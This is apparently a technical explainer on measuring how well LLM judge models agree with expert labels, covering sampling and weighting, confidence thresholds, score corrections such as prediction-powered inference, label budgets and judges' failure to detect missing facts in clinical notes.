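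The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. It depends only on the best estimate, which is 50% for both notes, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. Lail's formulas split the entropy into its two parts. The table adds note C, which no expert has labeled and for which the judge predicts an 80/20 split.

| Note | Predicted split | Expert labels | Total uncertainty | Irreducible part | Reducible part | Variance of the belief |
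|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 10, evenly split | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| B | 50/50 | None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| C | 80/20 | None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.027 |

One more label on B would reduce the expected squared error about seven times as much as one more label on A, and one more label on C would reduce it more than four times as much as one on A. But a team that ranks notes by total uncertainty would send A to the experts before C.

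Trust in the judge's predictions can vary by case. A regression on the labels already collected estimates it from features such as how closely a case resembles labeled ones and how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded.

Lail tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 crowd workers had marked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, predicted how the workers' answers would divide. Each pair started with 0 to 10 visible labels, and each selection rule then chose a tenth of the pairs for further labeling.

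| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most reducible uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than choosing at random. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking by reducible uncertainty. The regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so the pairs differed mainly in how many labels they already had.

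The experiment therefore supports spreading labels out, but is weak evidence on whether estimated trust adds anything. If a hospital's notes are all unlabeled, counting labels cannot rank them, so the method would have to rely on estimated trust, which the ChaosNLI experiment barely tested. The 83% is also an exploratory result. Lail had planned to rank pairs by a related score, the expected benefit of one more label, and that score's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. Specialists' labels might also behave differently from crowd workers' labels.

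The judge's stated confidence was a poor predictor of its mistakes. On ChaosNLI, it averaged about 90 out of 100 and had almost no relation to the judge's error. In another experiment, the judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence was 91 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost perfect.

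A reasonable starting point is to label many different cases once or twice before collecting a tenth opinion on a contested one. Cases that need a decision or will be used for testing may still need labels from several experts.

### Choosing cases to measure the judge

A random sample is the safest choice for measuring how often the judge agrees with experts. Because every case has the same chance of selection, agreement in the sample is a fair estimate of agreement overall. When dangerous outputs are rare, though, the sample will contain few of them, so teams often add cases that the judge flagged.

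Suppose a judge model flags 100 of 1,000 clinic notes as unsafe. Of these, 60 are unsafe, as are 18 of the 900 notes it passes. Experts read 50 of the flagged notes (half) and 50 of the passed notes (one in 18). If the samples are typical, they find 30 unsafe notes among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones.

| Judge's verdict | Notes | Notes experts read | Unsafe notes found | Weight | Estimated unsafe notes |
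|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Passed | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

In the sample, 31% of notes are unsafe and the judge catches 30 of every 31 unsafe notes, a sensitivity of 97%. The true figures are 7.8% and 77%. The sample greatly overstates the judge's sensitivity because experts read half of the unsafe notes the judge caught but only one in 18 of those it missed.

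Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each case in proportion to how unlikely experts were to see it:

weight = 1 / probability of selection

A flagged note had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts twice. A passed note had a 1 in 18 chance, so it counts 18 times. The estimated number of unsafe notes is 30 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 78, and the estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%.

The weights remove the bias, but the estimate still depends on which passed notes happen to be sampled. There is about a 36% chance that the 50 passed notes would include no unsafe ones, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. With two unsafe notes, it would be 63%. The only real remedy is to read more passed notes.

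The weights also work only if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If experts read only flagged notes, or only the 100 notes with the lowest confidence, they cannot calculate how many errors the rest contain. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, similarly warn that people who check mostly low-confidence answers see too few confident errors.

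Confidence can still help if a team uses it only to sort cases into groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by stated confidence, sampled randomly within each group, and weighted the results by group size. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even if the stated confidence is wrong. With 200 labels, a simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Grouping reduced the error to 2.5 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size, but increased it to 4.6 points when every group got the same number. The questions had known answers, so this test did not involve expert judgment.

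A team can also change how it selects cases as labels come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the chance of sending a case to a person may depend on the judges' outputs and on all earlier labels, but not on the label that person is about to give. The confidence intervals remain valid however often the team checks them, so it can stop paying for labels once the estimate is precise enough.

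How a team uses its labels may matter more than how it chooses which cases to label. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models, none newer than Qwen3, annotate texts for 37 social-science tasks. They compared three ways of choosing cases for human labels: picking at random, picking the cases where the language model stated the lowest confidence, and active sampling, in which a small model predicts where the language model is likely to be wrong.

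The choice between these made little difference compared with how the researchers used the labels. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels, they found effects that were not there 30% to 38% of the time, although their statistical tests should have done so only 5% of the time. A correction that accounted for the active sampling probabilities reduced false findings to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the tests then missed many more real effects. The human labels came from a mix of experts, research assistants and crowd workers.

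### Metric Match

A team with only a few dozen labels may care more about getting close to the right answer than about avoiding bias. *Metric Match*, which is designed for such teams, tries to find a small batch of cases on which a judge's agreement with experts will be close to its agreement over the whole collection.

Nobody knows in advance how well the judge agrees with experts, so the method uses its agreement with other language models as a stand-in. The judge and several other models score every case, and the method draws 20 random batches, each with as many cases as the experts can label. Experts then label the batch in which the judge's average correlation with the other models is closest to its average over the whole collection. For example, if the average is 0.70 for the collection and 0.55, 0.69 and 0.82 for three of the batches, the batch with 0.69 is the best of the three. The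 judge's correlation with the experts on the labeled batch is the estimate of its agreement with experts over the whole collection.

The researchers tested the method on 15 sets of human ratings from four datasets, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. One dataset was the physician-graded medical texts that Aali and colleagues used. The judge was GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than those from random batches, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

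When errors were averaged over 40 trials, *Metric Match* had a smaller error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons. In individual trials, its error was smaller only 53.8% of the time. A team evaluates its judge once, so its chance of getting a better estimate than random selection would give is only slightly above even. The advantage was largest with five or ten labels and had mostly disappeared by 50.

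The saving of $1,041.67 comes from needing 25 labels instead of 50 on the medical texts, at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. At $100 an hour, the saving would be about $208, which is still worthwhile because running the other models costs little.

*Metric Match* assumes that the judge's agreement with other models rises and falls from batch to batch along with its agreement with experts. If all the models miss the same clinical danger, a batch could appear representative by their labels and still contain none of the cases where experts would object. The method is therefore useful for a quick first estimate, but a random sample is better evidence that a judge is safe to use.

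### Deciding which verdicts to trust

Once a judge is in use, experts cannot check most of its verdicts. In selective judging, the team accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and sends the rest to a stronger model or a person. The team sets the threshold using labeled cases, so it can work even when the judge's confidence is too high.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold as follows:

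1. People label a calibration set, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case.
2. The team starts with a very high threshold and looks only at the cases that reach it.
3. It counts the judge's errors on those cases and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, with 90% confidence.
4. If the limit is within the target, the team lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation. It keeps the last threshold before the limit exceeds the target.

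Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, and 100 calibration cases reach the threshold. The threshold passes with five errors, because the upper limit on the error rate is about 9%, but fails with six, which raise the limit to just over 10%.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler condition for judges that choose between two answers:

errors − target rate × accepted cases ≤ −1

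With a 10% target and 100 accepted cases, nine errors pass because 9 − 10 = −1, but ten fail because 10 − 10 = 0. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting this condition. The −1 leaves room for the next case to be an error.

*SCOPE* allows nine errors where Jung and colleagues allow five because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within the target on average over many possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set could exceed the target. Jung and colleagues' threshold meets the target for at least 90% of calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates its judge once has good reason to prefer the stricter rule.

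A better measure of confidence lets the judge decide more cases. *SCOPE* shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities it gives each answer. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so the case counts as uncertain. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and measure how much the simulated annotators agree.

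Both methods' guarantees held in testing, but often because the judges left many cases undecided. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the four judges in *SCOPE* had error rates of 22% to 27% when they decided every case. With a 10% target, the error rate among accepted verdicts was just under 10%, but Qwen2.5-7B decided only 25% of the cases and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. With a 5% target, they decided only 2% and 7%. Stronger judges than these old models should be able to decide more cases, but a strict target can still leave most of them to the experts.

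**Routing.** Jung and colleagues reduced costs by starting with a cheap judge and passing each uncertain case to a stronger one. In one test on Chatbot Arena conversations, the judges were, in order, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. With a target of 85% agreement, the three models together decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 Turbo made 17.5% of the decisions. A specialist team could add an expert as the last step, who would see only the cases that no model can decide confidently.

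Those cases also tend to be the ones people disagree about. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of human annotators shared the majority view on cases the judge models decided, compared with 82% on cases the models left undecided. That is a good reason to have a person decide an individual case, but not to make such cases the main source of training labels, since some of their uncertainty is irreducible.

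Neither study used specialists' labels, and the calibration sets were large by specialist standards, with about 400 to 500 cases for Jung and colleagues and 1,000 for *SCOPE*. The guarantees also depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues' method still worked when the new outputs came from different chatbots, but the old threshold may not be reliable after a hospital replaces its AI scribe.

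A more serious limitation for medicine is that the guarantee covers all errors together. Judge A in the first section passed every note, although 5% were unsafe, and could easily have met a 10% error target. The team should therefore set a separate, much lower limit on the share of passed notes that are unsafe.

### Auditing the cases that the judge passed

Li, Li and colleagues point out that a judge in routine use is no longer just a measuring tool and can affect patients' care. Sending experts the outputs it flags is an efficient way to find harm, and low safety scores from the South African jury helped identify doubtful diagnoses. But this method cannot reveal dangers that the judge does not flag.

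Judge models rarely flag cases that are too hard for them. In the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians sometimes declined to grade the harder questions, but seven of the nine judges each declined to grade at most 0.51% of the answers. Using several judges and sending experts the cases on which the judges disagree can also miss problems. In the Rwandan study, nearly all the judges missed demographic bias, so their disagreements would not have revealed it.

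Teams should therefore keep part of the experts' time for a random audit of the outputs the judge passed. Every passed output needs some chance of being selected, however confident the judge was. The chance can be higher for outputs where a mistake would do more harm, such as notes about chest pain or chemotherapy doses, as long as the team records the probabilities and weights the results accordingly. The experts should not know which notes are part of the audit, or they may assume a passed note is fine.

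A small audit can detect a common failure but not rule out a rare one. To be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of passed notes are unsafe, experts would have to read about 230 randomly chosen ones and find none unsafe. The audit also has to take place where the judge is used, since Li, Li and colleagues warn that a judge that works well in one hospital may not work well in another.

When an audit finds a dangerous note, the experts can write a criterion for the problem, and the judge can apply it to all the notes it has already passed. This may turn up many similar cases from a single expert label. The note that prompted the new criterion then belongs with the development data, and the team needs a fresh random sample to test whether the revised judge catches the problem.

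## How many expert labels does it take to test a judge and correct its scores?

A team can use a random sample of expert labels to decide whether a judge model can replace an expert, or to estimate the true score of a system the judge has graded. These are separate problems, because a judge that is too lenient to replace an expert can still yield an accurate score after correction.

### Can the judge replace an expert?

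Agreement figures such as kappa have no natural pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure with a yes-or-no result. For each expert, it compares how closely the judge and that expert match the rest of the panel, so it needs no agreed correct answers.

1. At least three experts and the judge independently label the same random sample of items.
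2. The team leaves out one expert and measures how close the judge comes to the others on each item. For pass-or-fail labels, closeness is the share of the other experts who gave the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
3. The team measures the left-out expert's closeness in the same way. Whoever is closer wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share of wins is higher than the expert's share minus a cost allowance. If it is, the judge beats that expert.
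5. The team repeats this for every expert, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of experts that the judge beats, and the judge passes at 0.5 or more.

The cost allowance exists because a judge is much cheaper than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose three clinicians and a judge label 100 notes. With clinician A left out, the judge is closer to the other two on 12 notes, A is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count as wins for both, so the judge wins on 80% of notes and A on 88%. The judge's 8-point deficit is significantly smaller than the 20 points the test allows (t = −2.1, p = 0.02). If the results for the other two clinicians are similar, the judge counts as beating all three and passes with a winning rate of 1, even though each clinician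 was closer to the other two more often than the judge was.

A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, with the allowance setting the standard. With an allowance above 0.3, nearly every model in the study passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 almost none did. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their labels cost the most, but a wrong label is also likely to do the most harm in their fields. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a team can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. A hospital would have good reason to choose a much smaller allowance for safety criteria, and to do so before seeing the results.

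With an allowance of 0.2, the models that passed the test usually did so with 50 to 100 items, and with 0.1 they needed about 100 to 150. If three experts each label 100 items, the 300 labels would take 50 hours in total at the ten minutes per summary that Croxford and colleagues' physicians needed. With only three experts, the judge has to beat two of them to pass.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. Experts had labeled three of the datasets. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each beat three of four experts at rating emotional support for queer youth. No model passed at comparing chatbot conversations. No model passed at rating summaries at first, but three did once the prompt included four scored examples.

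The dataset closest to medicine consisted of skin images labeled by trained annotators. The models passed the test on color but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A team should therefore test each criterion separately. In law, Fan and colleagues applied the same test to their Zurich exam judges.

A judge can also pass the test without being able to find rare failures. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and the small model Mistral 7B passed on that criterion because it gave top scores about as often. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Similarly, a judge that approves every clinic note could pass if unsafe notes are rare. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

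The test also favors majority opinion. For yes-or-no labels, the best possible judge always votes with the panel's majority, so on the disputed Thai exam essays it would side with the two lenient examiners. Another version of the test uses a single expert and checks whether the judge's labels are closer to that expert's than non-experts' labels are. A team could make almost any judge pass this version by choosing weak non-experts.

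### Correcting a pass rate

Passing the test says nothing about how good the graded system is. For that, a team needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of error. The class to be found here is acceptable answers, so sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. (With unsafe notes as the class, as in some earlier examples, the two terms swap.)

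The judge's passes include acceptable answers that it recognized and unacceptable answers that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

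Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers. Experts label a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same system, and on these the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The judge wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable answers and wrongly passes 30% of the unacceptable ones. These errors shift the pass rate in opposite directions, and acceptable answers are more than three times as common, so the errors partly cancel and the judge's 80% is only three points too high.

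This judge would overrate any system with a true rate below about 86% and underrate any system above it. Its raw scores therefore make good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

Reporting the raw 80% with an ordinary margin of error is misleading. With 2,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 82%, which excludes the true 77%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a similar judge, such intervals almost never contained the true rate. A correct interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which come from only 200 labels:

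variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among the n judged answers and t is the corrected rate. The experts rated m₀ answers unacceptable and m₁ acceptable, about 46 and 154 in this example. The variance is 0.0012, which gives an interval from about 70% to 84%.

This interval is wider than the one from the experts' labels alone. The experts accepted about 77% of the 200 answers, which gives an interval of 71% to 83%. The corrected interval is wider because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many answers the experts accepted. In this example, 200 labels with the correction give about the same precision as 150 labels without the judge.

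Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's scores is better than counting expert labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited answers, both must be at least 0.85 when half the answers are acceptable, which is the most favorable case, and at least 0.93 when 90% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both tests used general chatbot data, not specialists' labels.

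A team can narrow the interval somewhat by changing the mix of labeled answers. Lee and colleagues start with about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers, estimate the judge's error rates, and calculate the best split for the rest. In the example, the best split is about 76 unacceptable and 124 acceptable answers, which reduces the margin of error from 6.8 to 6.4 points. But experts have to read the answers to know which are unacceptable, so this works best with an archive of labeled cases.

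### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average gap between expert and judge on the labeled set:

estimate = judge's average on the 2,000 + average of (expert − judge) on the 200

On the 200 labeled answers, the experts accept 77% and the judge passes 80%, so the average gap is −3 points. The estimate is 80% − 3% = 77%, the same as before, but the interval now runs from about 72% to 82%.

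To see how much the judge has contributed, compare the variances. For the expert labels alone, the variance is 0.77 × 0.23 / 200 = 0.00089. Prediction-powered inference has two sources of variance:

variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts) / 2,000 + (variance of the gap) / 200

The first term is 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 = 0.00008. The judge and the experts disagree on 10.8% of answers, which gives the gap a variance of 0.107, so the second term is 0.107 / 200 = 0.00053. The total is 0.00061. Using expert labels alone, it would take about 290 labels to be this precise, or about 1.45 times the 200 used here.

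An improved version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

estimate = experts' average + weight × (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200)

If the judge passes more of the labeled answers than of the rest, the experts probably received an easy sample, and the estimate moves down. A weight sets the size of this adjustment, with 1 giving the plain method and 0 ignoring the judge. The best weight here is about 0.66, which makes the estimate from 200 labels about as precise as one from 350 labels without the judge. With enough labels to estimate the weight well, the weighted method does no worse than expert labels alone, whereas the plain method can do worse if the judge is poor.

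*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the older correction based on sensitivity and specificity. There is little reason to use the older correction when the labeled answers are a random sample from the system under test.

### The doubling limit

More judge verdicts cannot make up indefinitely for a lack of expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the value of the labels can rise at most by a factor of

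1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is 0.47 and the factor is 1.88. Even if the judge graded a billion answers, the 200 labels would be worth no more than about 376.

Their main theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades gives acceptable answers. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using its scores is worth at most doubling the number of expert labels. For example, if 95% of a system's answers are acceptable, the limit applies to a judge that agrees with experts on 94% of them.

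In the plain version of the method, experts in effect measure how often the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong on 10% of answers and the system fails on 10%, measuring the judge's errors takes about as many labels as counting the system's failures. With the best weight on its scores, the judge helps somewhat, but never more than doubling the number of expert labels would.

Many judges fall well short of doubling the value of each expert label, and percent agreement is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save. For example, two judges might each agree with the experts on 90% of a system's answers, when 90% of those answers are acceptable. The first judge catches every failure but also rejects an equal number of acceptable answers. It can make each expert label worth up to 1.8 labels used without a judge. The second judge accepts every answer, so it saves no labels.

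The theorem has several assumptions:

- **Yes-or-no labels.** Both the judge and the experts give binary verdicts. For a judge that gives probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- **Random sampling.** Experts label a simple random sample. Sampling separately within groups of similar cases can do somewhat better.
- **An unbiased method that uses only the verdicts.** A method that also modeled the content of each case could in principle gain more.
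- **A judge no better than the system.** This is the assumption most likely to fail in specialist work, because checking an answer can be much easier than writing it.

A judge may make far fewer errors than the system it grades if it has an expert's reference answer or only has to check whether a note mentions a drug. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. The limit may also be higher when a strong judge grades a weak system. In the example above, the theorem does not apply because the judge agrees with the experts on 89% of answers and only 77% of answers are acceptable, but the factor is still below two.

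Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels judges could save on real data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The factor stayed below two except when they graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often much lower. When GPT-4 judged the chatbot conversations in MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Newer judges will not necessarily save more labels than these older models, because the systems they grade have improved too.

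The limit applies only to estimating a system's average score. It does not restrict how useful a judge can be for finding individual bad notes or for checking thousands of notes that no expert would otherwise read.

### Reusing labels for a new system

The older correction's one advantage is that its labels can come from a different system. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the true pass rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. If a new version of the system gives 90% acceptable answers and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge passes 88.5% of all answers. The older correction gives (0.885 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 90%, the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old gap of three points and report about 85%.

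But the judge's error rates often change. A better system may make subtler mistakes, which the judge is more likely to miss. Suppose specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while the true rate drops from 77% to 72%. The judge now passes 82.4% of answers, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 81%, so the system appears to have improved by four points when it actually got five points worse. Subtracting the old gap would also show an improvement, to about 79%.

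In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. Fiedler summarizes each judge by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one of the study's comparisons, using the same judge error rates for both answering models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

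J is also the divisor in the correction, so a low J magnifies every error. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.65, and about 11 points when J is 0.09. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with a confidence interval, and the difference in J between any two systems being compared. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the systems should not share labels. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

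*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* describes another way for rankings to go wrong. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks every one of those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score.

Changing the judge is as risky as changing the system. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A team should therefore settle on the judge's model, prompt and rubric before measuring its error rates. It can also estimate separate error rates for different kinds of output, as the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows.

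### Showing that failures stay below a limit

A hospital may care less about the exact pass rate than about whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that keeps the risk of approving a bad system at a chosen level, such as 5%, even though the judge's error rates are estimates. The guarantee is approximate when labels are few.

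Continuing the example, the judge flags 70% of unacceptable answers and 5% of acceptable ones. Suppose the limit is a 30% failure rate. A system exactly at the limit would have 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 24.5% of its answers flagged. The test then lowers this figure to allow for chance:

- If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the system would pass with fewer than 22.9% of answers flagged.
- Because the error rates come from 200 labels, the cutoff falls to 20.3%.

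The judge flagged 20%, so the system barely passes. Having to estimate the error rates causes a loss that Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap". Only more expert labels or reliable prior knowledge about the judge can reduce it.

The expert labels alone would have made a stronger case. Experts found about 23% of the 200 answers unacceptable, below the 24.7% cutoff for a direct test, and that margin is larger relative to the uncertainty than the margin with the judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps, and this judge does not meet it. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually did better than their own test. They defend their test mainly as a way to see what is wrong with a judge. The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, and did not involve specialist experts.

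All of these methods treat the expert label as the truth, so their confidence intervals don't account for disagreement among experts. They also need expert labels that weren't used to develop the judge.

### How many labels to plan for

The table shows the width of the 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, for the example above, where the true rate is 77% and the judge grades 2,000 further answers. The last column is for the judge's specificity. The widths use a normal approximation, which is rough at 50 labels.

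| Expert labels | Experts alone | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Prediction-powered, plain | Prediction-powered, best weight | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 53 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 37 |
| 200 | 11.7 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 26 |
| 500 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 17 |

Fifty labels can show that a system is mediocre rather than excellent, but little more. About 200 are enough to place its score within four or five points either way. Small improvements are much harder to detect. Experts working alone would need to label about 1,000 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of telling a 77% system from an 82% one. Using this judge could reduce the number of labels by a little under half at best. Having both systems answer the same cases would also help.

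The table counts independent answers, so a team that grades with rubrics should not count each criterion as a separate label. If an expert marks ten criteria on one answer and the verdicts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 3.6 independent verdicts. The team can account for this simply by resampling whole answers instead of single verdicts when it calculates the interval.

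Estimates of the judge's error rates are much less certain than the overall score. Only about 46 of 200 labeled answers are unacceptable, so the interval for specificity is 26 points wide. The uncertainty is even greater when failures are rare. If 2% of clinic notes are unsafe, 200 random labels will include about four unsafe notes. A judge that catches all four could still miss more than half of all unsafe notes, because the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 40% to 100%.

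Rare failures also make the judge less useful for estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose the judge still catches 70% of unsafe notes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of notes are unsafe, most of its flags are false alarms. With plain prediction-powered inference, 200 expert labels would then give an estimate only as precise as about 66 expert labels would give without the judge. Even with the best weight on the judge's scores, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 230 labels.

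To measure a judge's catch rate of around 90% to within ten points, experts need about 35 unsafe notes. If 2% of notes are unsafe, a random sample would need about 1,750 notes to contain that many. About 160 notes flagged by the judge would also include 35 unsafe ones. But to measure what the judge misses, experts must also read notes it passed, and 500 of those would contain only about three unsafe ones.

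Showing that failures are very rare takes even more labels. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of notes are unsafe, experts would have to read about 230 notes and find none unsafe. For a limit of one in a thousand, they would have to read about 2,300, and if one of those were unsafe, they would have to read well over a thousand more.

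## Which errors do agreement figures hide, and what happens when systems are tuned to the judge?

A judge model can agree with experts on most cases and still miss one kind of error nearly every time. Judge A in the first section, for example, passed every unsafe note. The problem gets worse when a team uses the judge's scores to improve the system, because the team will tend to keep the errors the judge overlooks.

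### Missing facts

Omissions like the missing emergency instruction in the first section's example made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three human audits of AI-written notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice such omissions.

The team could not use clinicians' notes as an answer key, because all 98 it checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Instead, models listed the facts in each transcript, and the team used the list to repair the clinician's note. It then removed one fact from the repaired note, or added or altered one for comparison. This gave 293 pairs of notes that differ by a missing fact and 202 that differ by an added or altered one.

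Eight judge designs graded the notes, all using the same GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. They differed in whether the judge checked accuracy alone or completeness too, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. The researchers measured how often the flawed note scored below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across the designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

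A hospital has no complete version of each note to compare it with, so it needs a judge that can flag an incomplete note without one. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 notes, assuming that 100 of them lack a fact.

| Method | Omissions found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 8 | 59 |
| Verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 42 | 289 |
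| Separate check of each fact | 25 | 24 |
| One prompt that lists the facts and checks them, with reasoning | 37 | 56 |

The two methods at the bottom work better because they replace an open question with narrow ones. The judge can check whether a note records an allergy to clindamycin, but "Is anything missing?" gives it no text to examine. For the separate checks, a model lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step drops weak facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then looks for each remaining fact, about 38 per note, and flags the note if a critical one is absent.

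Flagging a note for a single missing critical fact matters because an average coverage score would hide the omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's coverage by less than three percentage points. Intact notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so no cutoff separated them well.

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth of the price of the separate checks if each consultation has one note. But it returns only a score, while the separate checks name the missing fact. Neither method solves the problem, and the single prompt missed 63% of all omissions and 41% of the critical ones. Its cutoff also failed on real notes from commercial scribes, so Fox and colleagues had to set a new one for those notes.

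The near-chance results partly reflect the choice of model and settings. Turning on reasoning raised one design's score from 57% to 67% on a held-out set of pairs. A Gemini-family judge, which could not run without reasoning, detected about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Current judges may therefore do better than the eight designs, but missing facts remained much harder to detect than added ones with both changes.

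### Agreeing for different reasons

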